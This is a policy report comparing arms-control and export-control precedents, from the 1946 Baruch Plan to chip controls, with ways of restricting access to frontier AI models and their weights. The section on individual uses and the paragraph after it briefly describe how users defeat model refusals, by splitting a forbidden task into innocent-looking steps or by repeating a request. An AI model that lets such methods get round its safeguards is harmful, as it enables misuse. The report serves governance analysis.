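# Arms-control and access-restriction precedents for advanced AI

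## What are the ways of deciding who may hold a dangerous technology?

Governments have had to decide who may hold dangerous new technologies such as nuclear weapons, nerve gas and long-range missiles. Their answers have ranged from treaties that bind almost every state to informal understandings among a few exporting countries. They now face the same question about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some officials, companies and researchers want a few holders to keep the most capable systems, known as frontier models, under close control, while others want those systems to spread widely.

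Much of the dispute concerns model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. A developer can keep the weights private and sell use of the model over the internet, which is called hosted access. It can also publish the weights for anyone to download, and the model is then called open-weight.

The argument for control rests largely on irreversibility. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that governments may one day judge AI development too dangerous to continue unchecked, but may by then be unable to restrain it because chips have spread too far, training has become too cheap or someone has released a catastrophically dangerous model. Nobody knows in advance when it will be too late, so Barnett wants governments to act before the evidence is clear.

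Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July, makes the opposite case. Its signatories include OpenAI, Google, Meta and the chip designer Nvidia, but not Anthropic. They argue that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own, keep customers from depending on one provider, and give defenders against cyberattacks tools comparable to the attackers'. They concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them. Many of them sell chips, cloud computing or services built on open models, and would profit if those models were widely used. But Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), a commentary from a Washington research institute, reaches a similar conclusion and warns that American rules penalising open models would cede leadership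 in them to other countries.

Asawa and Gonzalez write in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* that one side fears a few laboratories will accumulate too much power, while the other fears powerful models will spread without adequate oversight. They think it is a mistake to treat these as the only two outcomes. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes one middle option, a tiered system in which developers may open a model further as they show that doing so is safe.

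The dispute divides less neatly by country than commentators often suggest. Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path* describes the United States as betting on control and China on diffusion. But Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that when the Chinese leader Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in a July 2026 speech, he also called for AI to be secure and controllable. And the open letter came mostly from American companies.

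### Terms

Arms control means agreed limits on developing, producing, holding or using a weapon or the technology behind it. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, sorts these limits by the stage of a weapon's life at which they apply. Some block access to the underlying technology. Others, such as the bans on land mines and cluster munitions, allow access to the technology but forbid making or stockpiling the weapon. Still others permit the weapon but limit its numbers, or regulate only its use in war. States have sometimes restrained themselves through a tacit understanding rather than a treaty, but most of the time they compete in weapons without any agreement.

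Nonproliferation means keeping a capability from spreading to those who do not have it. By itself, it places no obligations on those who already do.

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. A nuclear reactor produces electricity and also plutonium, and the chemical industry routinely makes some of the ingredients of poison gas. AI is an extreme case. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, liken it to electricity or the internal combustion engine, and note that private industry, not the military, does most of the development. Restricting a dual-use technology deprives people of its civilian benefits, so agreements often offer those benefits as an inducement to join. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, found this in two of the five arrangements they studied. The international agencies for atomic energy and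 for chemical weapons both support peaceful uses in their member states.

Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether parties keep an agreement. States do it by inspecting sites, watching from satellites, exchanging data and spying. An inspector who can confirm that a rival is complying may also learn where that rival is vulnerable, and Lamberth and Scharre count this among the main reasons states refuse inspections.

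An export control is a national rule that requires a licence before goods, software or knowledge may go to foreigners. Cremean (2026) explains that American export controls can cover services, information and money as well as physical goods, and can restrict transfers to foreign people as well as to foreign countries. A government can impose an export control alone, without the consent of the people it excludes.

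### Seven kinds of settlement

Past answers to the question of who may hold a dangerous technology fall into roughly seven kinds.

| Kind of settlement | Who may hold the technology | Example |
|---|---|---|
| International ownership | A common authority, and no single state | The American plan of 1946 for atomic energy |
| Bargain between holders and non-holders | Those who already have it; the rest forgo it in return for benefits | The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 |
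| Ban on everyone | Nobody | The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 |
| Cap between rivals | Each rival, up to an agreed number | New START, between the United States and Russia, 2011 to 2026 |
| Suppliers' agreement | The suppliers and the buyers they approve | The Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use exports |
| Renunciation when power changes hands | Nobody in the country concerned, once the old holder gives it up | South Africa's nuclear bombs, dismantled before majority rule |
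| Deliberate sharing | Anyone the holder chooses to help, usually for civilian use | Atoms for Peace, the American programme launched in 1953 |

These approaches differ most in whose consent they need. A ban or a bargain works only on states that sign it, so its drafters have to make signing worthwhile. Suppliers can shut out a buyer without its consent, but only while nobody else sells the same thing. A cap between two rivals needs both to agree. A renunciation may need only one government's decision, though that decision usually comes as part of a much larger political change. Sharing requires recipients only to accept any conditions attached.

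In practice, states combine these methods. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for instance, relies on inspections, suppliers' restraint and help with civilian nuclear power. Current proposals for AI also combine methods. Barnett's scheme would ban every state from training models above a certain size, and would be built around an agreement between the United States and China, each bringing in its allies. American controls on AI chips are a form of supplier restriction. Publishing model weights is an unusually complete form of deliberate sharing, because the publisher has no practical way to enforce conditions afterwards.

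### Where access to AI can be restricted

The developer of a frontier model acquires chips, runs a long training process on them, stores the resulting weights, and offers the model to users, who use it for particular purposes. A government or a company can restrict access at each of these stages, but each restriction leaves gaps.

Specialised chips supply most of the computing power (compute) that developers use to train and run AI models. These chips are a chokepoint, an input that is hard to make and has few suppliers, so controlling it controls what people build from it. Barnett notes that a small number of factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips, and that those factories depend on equally few suppliers for advanced memory and for the machines that print the finest circuits. New chips are therefore much easier to control than chips already sold. Smugglers move some of the sold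 chips out of sight, and governments may stockpile others before a restriction begins.

A buyer can also use a chip without possessing it, by renting time in a data centre abroad. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved against this practice with a rule on sales to data centres run by third parties. The rule requires licences for shipments to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil. According to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), the purpose is to stop Chinese customers from using computing capacity in those countries remotely.

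**Training runs.** Governments could instead leave chips on sale and limit what developers do with them. Under the scheme Barnett analyses, states would prohibit any training run above a set amount of compute, gather all large groups of chips into monitored data centres, and check one another's compliance. People could keep using existing models. Limiting training is attractive because training is hard to hide. A frontier model may need 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run.

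Research progress makes a limit based on computing power less effective over time. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slow rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 3,700 in three years, for a training run of the same length. At the fast rate, it would take fewer than 30 in two years. Developers are also learning to spread one training run over many small, separate sites, each of which might fall below the size that inspectors monitor. A government could respond by lowering the threshold, which would mean monitoring many more owners, or by restricting the research itself, which is harder to police.

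A rule could also restrict the data used in a training run and the abilities of the resulting model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives the example of an agreement that limits computer code to 5 percent of the training data and requires the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research ability. The difficulty is that tests can show what a model can do but cannot yet establish the most it could do.

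**Model weights.** After training, a dangerous model is a set of files. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Training leaves many copies on many chips, so a developer who deletes a model cannot prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. Barnett regards this as an unsolved problem and the main reason to stop a dangerous model before training rather than after.

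Restricting access to a model's weights means keeping them secret and secure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025, but cites research suggesting that AI data centres could not withstand the most capable attackers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also considers company security unlikely to stop a well-resourced state. Once weights are public, hosting sites can take them down, which hinders casual misusers but does not affect copies people have already saved.

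A developer that keeps its model weights private also cannot stop another from publishing a model nearly as good. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, matched closed models four months older on the short tasks and one almost seven months older on the networks. In 2025 the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the tests covered only hacking. The institute also cautions that open models may not repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026. Still, this evidence suggests that keeping weights private gives defenders only months to prepare, and perhaps only a few.

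*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues against relying on restrictions on model weights. It reasons that weights are more like encryption software than uranium-enrichment centrifuges because anyone can copy them instantly, and that closing access to them pushes the risk into places where governments see less. It proposes placing controls in hardware instead.

Under **hosted access**, a developer keeps the model's weights but can still let millions of people use the model, and can choose how much they may do with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a range of options: use through a single application, use through a programming interface that lets customers build the model into their own software, and permission to fine-tune the model (train it further for a special purpose). With any of these, the developer can watch for misuse, ban users, fix faults for everyone at once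 or withdraw the model. AISI stresses that an open release permanently gives up all these controls.

A developer can host a model without knowing who its users are. In June 2026 a US order required a licence for foreigners to use two Anthropic models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that the company could not check nationalities in real time and switched the models off for everybody. Hosting also does not fully contain a model's capabilities, because other developers can train a new model on its answers, a technique called distillation. The signatories of the open letter defend distillation as a normal method but accept that the law should deal with unlawful extraction from closed models. The public must also rely on the host, since outsiders may be unable to see when a closed model fails.

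The narrowest approach is to restrict **individual uses**, so that people can have the model but it refuses particular requests, such as help with a weapon. Developers train models to decline these requests and add filters that screen inputs and outputs. These safeguards stop much accidental harm and careless misuse, but determined users get round them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions one project that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, and explains that a user can split a forbidden task into steps that each look innocent. Many requests are also ambiguous, because a security engineer and a thief may ask the same question about a flaw in a program.

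States can also restrict how a technology is used without limiting who may hold it. Lamberth and Scharre consider a ban on all military AI unworkable, but they think states could prohibit some applications if the prohibition is clear and states can verify compliance.

The later restrictions depend on the earlier ones. If a model's weights leak, the developer loses control over hosting and most controls on individual uses. AISI found that refusals barely hindered its tests of open models, and it got past the few it met in one model by repeating the request. Chips can still be controlled after a leak, but the controls have to become far more intrusive, because inspectors would need to watch the small machines that can run a model as well as the large ones that can train it.

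### Questions for comparing the cases

Wasil and colleagues compared their five arrangements by purpose, the monitoring body's powers, governance and instances of non-compliance. Those categories suit treaties and international agencies but fit less well where a departing government scrapped its own weapons or a supplier declined to sell. Five simpler questions apply to all seven kinds of settlement: who gave up what, what they got in return, who checked, what happened to those who refused, and how long the arrangement lasted.

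A state that gives up a weapon it hardly needed has shown little about whether it would give up a decisive one. In return, it may be promised money, technology, security or only equal restraint from its rival, and any of these promises can fail after the weapon is gone. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors to check compliance, and Wasil and colleagues recount that the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme while bound by the treaty, until defectors exposed it.

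Different bodies often check compliance and punish violations. The International Atomic Energy Agency can report a violation to the United Nations Security Council but cannot impose a penalty, so what happens to a state that refuses to comply depends on what powerful states are willing to do. How long an agreement lasted can also be hard to determine. Russia halted inspections under New START in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, yet both governments said they would keep to the treaty's numerical limits, though neither could still confirm this by inspection.

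## When can a technology be controlled, and does AI qualify?

Rivals that build up weapons at the same pace end up no safer and a good deal poorer. They could save the money by agreeing to stop, but they rarely do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the usual explanation, fear that the other side will cheat in secret, is only part of the reason, because a state can prove its honesty by letting inspectors look wherever they like. The problem is that inspectors who check a base for banned missiles also learn how it is defended.

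### The price of letting inspectors in

Coe and Vaynman model one state that might arm and another that monitors it. Monitoring must detect cheating well enough to deter the first state from trying it. It must also reveal so little about the first state that the second would rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned. If no level of access meets both conditions, no deal is possible.

Suppose, for illustration, that a state would gain 60 points by cheating undetected and lose 40 if caught. Cheating has no expected benefit once the chance of detection reaches 60 percent, because the expected gain (0.4 × 60) then equals the expected loss (0.6 × 40). Suppose also that the inspecting state values the deal at 30 points. It will break the deal if it can gain more than 30 points by exploiting the information it has collected.

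| Access (all figures invented) | Chance of detecting cheating | Inspecting state's gain from exploiting what it learns, at an isolated site | The same gain at a site that holds other secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Visits with notice | 50% | 10 | 20 |
| Visits at short notice | 70% | 20 | 45 |
| Visits anywhere, at any time | 95% | 50 | 90 |

Short-notice visits work at the isolated site because they detect enough cheating, and the 20 points the inspecting state could gain by breaking the deal are less than the deal is worth. Neither kind of visit works at the site with other secrets, because visits with notice miss too much cheating and short-notice visits give the inspecting state a reason to break the deal.

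The agreement could work without on-site inspections if better satellites detected 60 percent of cheating. The parties could also limit something less decisive. If undetected cheating gained only 15 points, a detection rate of about 27 percent would deter it, and the existing satellites would be enough. Coe and Vaynman expect a cap of a hundred nuclear weapons to need less monitoring than a complete ban because a few hidden bombs would matter less under a cap. They also show that if inspections revealed only whether the parties were complying, some deal would always be possible, however much they could gain by cheating.

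Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq. By 1996 Saddam Hussein had suspended his nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, but his officials kept obstructing United Nations inspectors. The office that had hidden the programmes also ran his personal security, so inspecting it would have exposed how he was guarded. He had reason to worry, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections had not also exposed Saddam's security, Iraq would have opened up and the 2003 war would not have happened. That conclusion may be too strong, since a government that wanted Saddam gone might not have settled for his disarmament.

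Their evidence from the years between the world wars is stronger, because the same governments succeeded in limiting one kind of weapon and failed with others. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them, and the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspections, which Britain refused, partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low and it wanted to hide this.

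The arms races that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure does not show how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

One possible remedy is a neutral inspector who reports only whether a state is complying. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* counts 99 arrangements for verifying compliance between 1959 and 2015. International bodies carried out the inspections in only 21 percent of them, and in most, the parties inspected each other. A neutral body helps only if both sides trust it to report honestly and keep spies out, and the one in Iraq failed to keep spies out.

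### Silos and fermenters

Some technologies make the trade-off much worse than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) traces this to two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When distinguishability is low, inspectors have to look closely, and when integration is high, a close look also reveals a lot of unrelated information. Vaynman and Volpe rated 24 military technologies on both properties and compared the ratings with the history of negotiations.

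| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: limits that satellites could check | Warships and combat aircraft: limits with few or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear material: limits with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology: almost no working limits |

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) illustrates the extremes with missile silos and fermenters. A silo is large, fixed in place and visible from orbit. A fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the plant around it may be full of trade secrets unrelated to weapons. These difficulties are one reason, along with several political ones, that the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors.

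Integration into the wider economy does not by itself determine whether a technology can be controlled. The chemical industry supplies nearly every other industry, and it is as hard to tell from outside what a chemical plant is making as it is for a biological one, yet the industry accepted inspections. Vaynman and Volpe explain that governments already regulated it heavily and that by the 1990s it had few secrets left worth stealing. Biotechnology firms, whose research was still moving fast, fought inspection, and AI companies today are in much the same position.

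A technology can also change category. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964, when Soviet space rockets and missiles shared boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, the space rockets were still on open pads, and the two governments agreed on limits. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the agreement mainly to the change in the rockets, whereas Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Both changes came in the same few years, so the episode cannot show which mattered more. Either way, it suggests that engineers can sometimes make a technology easier to control.

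### Wanting a limit and being able to keep it

Even perfect inspections are no use if states do not want the limit. Lamberth and Scharre treat desirability as a balance between a weapon's military value and its perceived horribleness, by which they mean cruelty, indiscriminate effects or a tendency to destabilise. Most states have renounced chemical weapons, but the nuclear powers keep their far more horrible nuclear weapons because they are so useful. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control works best on weapons that are not especially valuable. That is discouraging for efforts to limit frontier AI, which many governments expect to be very valuable.

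In their account, feasibility has four parts: the rule must be clear, states must be able to obey it, they must be able to verify that others do, and the number of states whose agreement is needed should be small. Clear rules are hard to write for a new technology. Before the First World War, governments banned poison gas delivered by projectile, and Germany released it from canisters instead. States can also break a rule by accident. Early in the Second World War, Germany and Britain avoided bombing each other's cities, until German crews hit central London by mistake in August 1940 and the restraint collapsed within weeks.

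Lamberth and Scharre find that it matters surprisingly little whether an agreement is legally binding. States have broken binding treaties and kept informal understandings, and they usually hold back because they fear a rival will respond in kind.

AI does badly on several of these tests. It has no agreed definition, so a rule against "AI" would be about as vague as a rule against "industry". Compliance is hard to verify because a weapon with banned software may look the same as one without it, and its owner can install the software after the inspectors leave. Lamberth and Scharre suggest limiting things that outsiders can see. For example, a treaty could ban all small armed drones, whether or not they can choose their own targets. AI does better on timing, because armed forces give up a weapon more readily before they depend on it.

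### The treaty record

Few past agreements had strong inspections. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, someone with a right of access checks what states say. At the second, states report on themselves and nobody checks. At the third, they can only raise concerns with one another, and at the lowest there is no oversight. Nearly 40 percent of the agreements are at the lowest level, more than at any other.

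New agreements with verification peaked at 17 in the 1990s. There were none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, one of which, New START, has since expired.

The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes the database behind these figures as a comprehensive overview, but Wan and colleagues did the analysis at a two-day research event, and some of their labels are imprecise. For instance, they call the top level "independent verification", although the parties themselves did most of the inspecting.

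They also suggest an explanation, which is that states accept verification when they trust each other and are both highly vulnerable. The counts cannot establish this. They include only signed agreements, so they cannot show why some negotiations succeed and others fail. The peak came as the Cold War ended, when trust, Soviet politics and military budgets were all changing at once. An agreement without formal oversight is also not always weak, since the naval treaties had no inspectors because they did not need them. The drop after 2000 could partly reflect earlier success, because a treaty already in force does not need to be signed again.

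Other research suggests different causes. An analysis in War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, finds that rivals have reached agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that agreements require trust. According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement*, a 2026 book by Jane Vaynman, uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make agreement possible. A 2026 Alva Myrdal Centre article that also draws on the Uppsala data identifies domestic politics as the binding constraint and raises the question of who at home will bear the burden of keeping an agreement. Coe and Vaynman would answer that domestic opponents are powerful mainly because no safe level of inspection would satisfy them. Settling this would require comparing successful and failed talks.

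### Is the nuclear comparison any use?

Much of this history concerns nuclear weapons, and many writers doubt that it applies to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case and collects objections to the comparison.

The most basic difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that a nuclear bomb is a single kind of weapon, while AI is a general-purpose technology. Private companies also lead AI development. McNamara, in a briefing for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which governments built and have kept closely guarded. AI is also digital, so people can copy it and inspectors may not be able to detect it. People disagree about how dangerous it is, and there has been no event like the bombing of Hiroshima to settle the argument. Finally, AI changes faster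 than diplomats usually work.

Hatz accepts these differences but thinks they weaken the nuclear comparison less than critics suppose, because few of the works she reviewed propose simply copying a nuclear institution. Some borrow concepts such as mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither nuclear power will attack because the other could destroy it in return. One group adapted this into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each power holds back from a bid for dominance because its rivals could sabotage its AI projects. Other works draw warnings from nuclear history. Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies got into the wartime American bomb project and concluded that AI developers should not put off safety work in the hope that secrecy will give them time for it later. Still others use proposals from the 1940s to show that governments have seriously considered radical measures before.

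Hatz argues that the differences between nuclear technology and AI can be instructive. If a nuclear policy worked because uranium is scarce and physical, AI policymakers know to look for inputs to AI that are also scarce and physical. This is a good defence of studying the nuclear case, though it does not show that any particular lesson is right. Her method also favours the comparison, because she included only works that engage closely with nuclear history and make recommendations for AI. This leaves out people who looked at the comparison and abandoned it. There is only one nuclear history, so nobody can check what would have happened under other policies.

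### Chips, training runs and weights

Vaynman and Volpe expect limits on military AI to fail because it will be hard to distinguish from civilian AI and highly integrated. That may be right about AI as a whole, but the parts a government might control differ from one another almost as much as missile silos and fermenters do.

In an appendix, Vaynman and Volpe rate semiconductors as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, like cyber weapons. They left semiconductors out of their main analysis because chips are components rather than weapons and because states have never seriously tried to limit them by treaty. Chips are also harder to detect than uranium, which is radioactive.

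But these ratings matter most where a state has to let inspectors in. A supplier doesn't need inspections to refuse to sell chips. Lamberth and Scharre add that such a refusal can work even if some chips leak, because training a leading model takes so many that smuggling small quantities achieves little. The rule can be clear, since engineers can measure a chip's performance, and only a few supplier countries need to agree. Chips are therefore better suited to export controls than to a treaty on how people use them. This may not last, because controls also give foreign manufacturers a reason to redesign their products without American technology.

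Daley places large training clusters between the silo and the fermenter. They are hard to hide, but the same cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector checking the size of a country's training run might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. The answers would also show how quickly the country could mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

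Better monitoring tools may make it harder for rival states to reach an agreement. Daley points out that the AI systems that could spot a forbidden run could also infer secrets from harmless-looking records, including old records that a rival has stored. A state that fears this will hand over less, and its rival will be less certain and ask for more. Daley proposes monitoring that reveals only whether a state is complying. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work against a determined state.

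Governments, not engineers, would also have to decide how much doubt about compliance to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven, but neither figure came from seismology. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspections.

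For these reasons Daley examines a modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare their large training runs and let each other monitor them. The agreement would not cap the runs. Even this requires both governments to value being warned of the other's progress more than being able to surprise the other. A government that expected a short lead to become permanent dominance would have little reason to warn its rival. A limit on computing power also only roughly limits a model's ability, since developers can improve a finished model by letting it reason for longer. Training runs are still the most likely subject for a treaty between rivals, because monitors can see them before the dangerous model exists.

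A trained model's weights meet almost none of the conditions that make a technology controllable. A copy can be stored on any drive, so inspectors verifying that a country had none would have to search its computers wherever they were. That is the most intrusive kind of inspection and exposes the most secrets. A limit on possession would also need the cooperation of everyone able to store the files. In a review, Hatz finds no direct nuclear parallel to the release of trained weights.

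Publishing weights is easier to detect than possessing them because publication is public. If two governments agreed to keep models above a certain level of ability unpublished, neither would need inspectors to notice a breach, though they might argue over whether the weights were released, leaked or stolen. Vaynman and Volpe recommend this general kind of agreement, which limits behaviour rather than possession, for technologies that cannot be inspected effectively. They acknowledge that states could respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

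## Why did international ownership of atomic energy fail in 1946?

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international authority take over the dangerous parts of the atomic industry worldwide. It offered to dispose of its bombs once that system worked. The Soviet Union would not agree, and the plan had failed within a year. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a rare moment when influential people in a state with a monopoly seriously considered giving it up.

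The plan began in the State Department, which needed a position to take to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. A committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, asked five consultants for proposals. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, chaired the group. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb, did most of the drafting, and the other three were company executives. The consultants' work, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

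### Why inspection would not be enough

The consultants first looked for a system of inspection, but gave up on it as the main safeguard in a passage reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. If nations could run reactors on only a promise not to make bomb material in them, inspectors would have to work out what each owner intended. The consultants thought such a ban would even encourage cheating, because rival governments would still be competing in the same field.

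The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed to remove the rivalry between nations by giving the dangerous work to an international Atomic Development Authority. The Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that turned them into bomb material, and do all research on atomic explosives. Nations and companies could do less dangerous work under licence. This would make inspection much simpler, because any uranium plant outside the Authority's control would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

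The Authority would also spread its plants and stockpiles among many countries. If the agreement collapsed and governments seized those on their territory, no country would get them all.

The scheme depended on a workable line between safe and dangerous activities. The consultants took a risk by relying on Oppenheimer's suggestion to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another isotope, so that the fuel could produce power but not an explosion. They admitted in their report that a country with enough skill and equipment could reverse the process. Other scientists soon criticised the idea, and Zaidi and Dafoe consider it misguided.

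The report also left open when the United States would stop making bombs. Acheson's committee wrote only that this had to happen at some stage.

### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal. Baruch kept the Authority but left private business a larger role in mining and refining, and he made the plan tougher on violators. His speech of 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations. The consultants had relied on openness and cooperation instead, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's history of the episode.

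Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five great powers could veto a penalty, and Baruch wanted to abolish that veto in atomic matters. According to Time's *Faces to the Sun*, delegates privately called this unrealistic. Abolishing the veto was probably also unnecessary. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann argued that if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation in the United Nations would break down anyway, so a veto would make little difference. The other signatories could still go to war. Zaidi and Dafoe think Baruch praised the no-veto clause so highly in public that he left himself little room to drop it.

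The order of steps mattered more. Baruch wanted an early survey of the world's uranium and thorium, including the Soviet Union's, but the United States would stop making bombs only once the whole control system was working effectively.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with disarmament first. As Zaidi and Dafoe describe his plan, the parties would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws. One committee would organise exchanges of atomic information and another would make sure states kept the agreement. Both would be under the Security Council, where the veto would still apply.

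| When | What happens | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| **American plan** | | |
| During the talks | The United States discloses enough science for others to judge the plan | The United States, slightly |
| Once the Authority exists | The Authority surveys uranium and thorium, and receives most of the remaining science | Mainly the Soviet Union, which reveals its ore and the state of its programme |
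| As the Authority grows | It takes control of raw materials, then of production plants | The Soviet Union, which gives up its route to a bomb while the United States still has bombs |
| Once control fully works | The United States stops making bombs and disposes of those it has | The United States |
| **Soviet plan** | | |
| On entry into force | All parties renounce making and using atomic bombs | The United States, the only country with any |
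| Within three months | The United States destroys its bombs | The United States |
| No fixed date | A committee checks compliance, subject to the veto | The Soviet Union, but only as far as it allows |

Acheson's committee estimated that the early disclosures, the first risk to the United States, might save a well-equipped country as much as a year on a five-year bomb programme.

The risk to the Soviet Union was harder to quantify. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, pointed out that the Soviets had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of their atomic research and American ignorance of their uranium. Baruch was asking them to give up both at the start, after which the United States could decide whether to continue. Inspections would also have revealed the locations of Soviet atomic plants, which American bombers could then target. Moscow also could not expect a neutral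 decision on when each stage was complete. Proposed treaty terms in a press report reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* would have left that decision to the Atomic Energy Commission, and the United States and its allies dominated the United Nations.

### The vote and what followed

At the end of December the Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without the Soviet Union, so the majority meant little. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes the preceding six months as a debate in name only, in which neither side changed its position.

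Both countries had kept working on bombs throughout, and the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949. The number of atomic bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a forum post of June 2026, recounts that the United Nations dissolved the Commission in 1952 and that the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, was much weaker than the Authority would have been.

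### Who or what was to blame?

One explanation is that Stalin wanted a bomb and no plan would have stopped him. He committed fully to the Soviet project after Hiroshima, and he opposed admitting foreign inspectors. University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that he and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think a deal was possible or desirable. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, but added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his either, which makes the Soviet decision partly a response to the American one.

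A second explanation is that the plan failed mainly because the United States insisted on keeping its lead until the end. *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance*, a 2025 study by Boudreaux and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, takes this view. According to Hatz's summary, it concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw an attempt to cement American dominance. The study contrasts the plan with the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading further.

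American officials wanted to keep the bomb for reasons beyond dominance. The US army was demobilizing while the Soviet army remained in eastern Europe, and officials counted on the bomb to offset the imbalance in troops. But Baruch and his advisers also preferred no deal to a less favourable one, because they expected the American lead to last for decades.

Secrecy did much to sustain that expectation. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years. The science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four. Groves believed that the United States and its allies could monopolise the world's uranium, but he kept the effort to do so secret, so few people could challenge his forecast. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima. If officials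 had expected this, they might have valued their monopoly less. They might also have been more willing to attack while it lasted, so better information would not necessarily have helped the plan.

Domestic politics explains the choice of Baruch better than it explains the plan's failure. Truman picked him largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him, and soon regretted it. Baruch rewrote the Acheson-Lilienthal Report partly because he refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants behind it. In September 1945 about 70 percent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90 percent thought other countries would soon build one anyway. A less proud negotiator might have dropped the quarrel over the veto, but would still have had to defend the order of steps, because the original report, like Baruch's version, left the handover of American bombs to the end.

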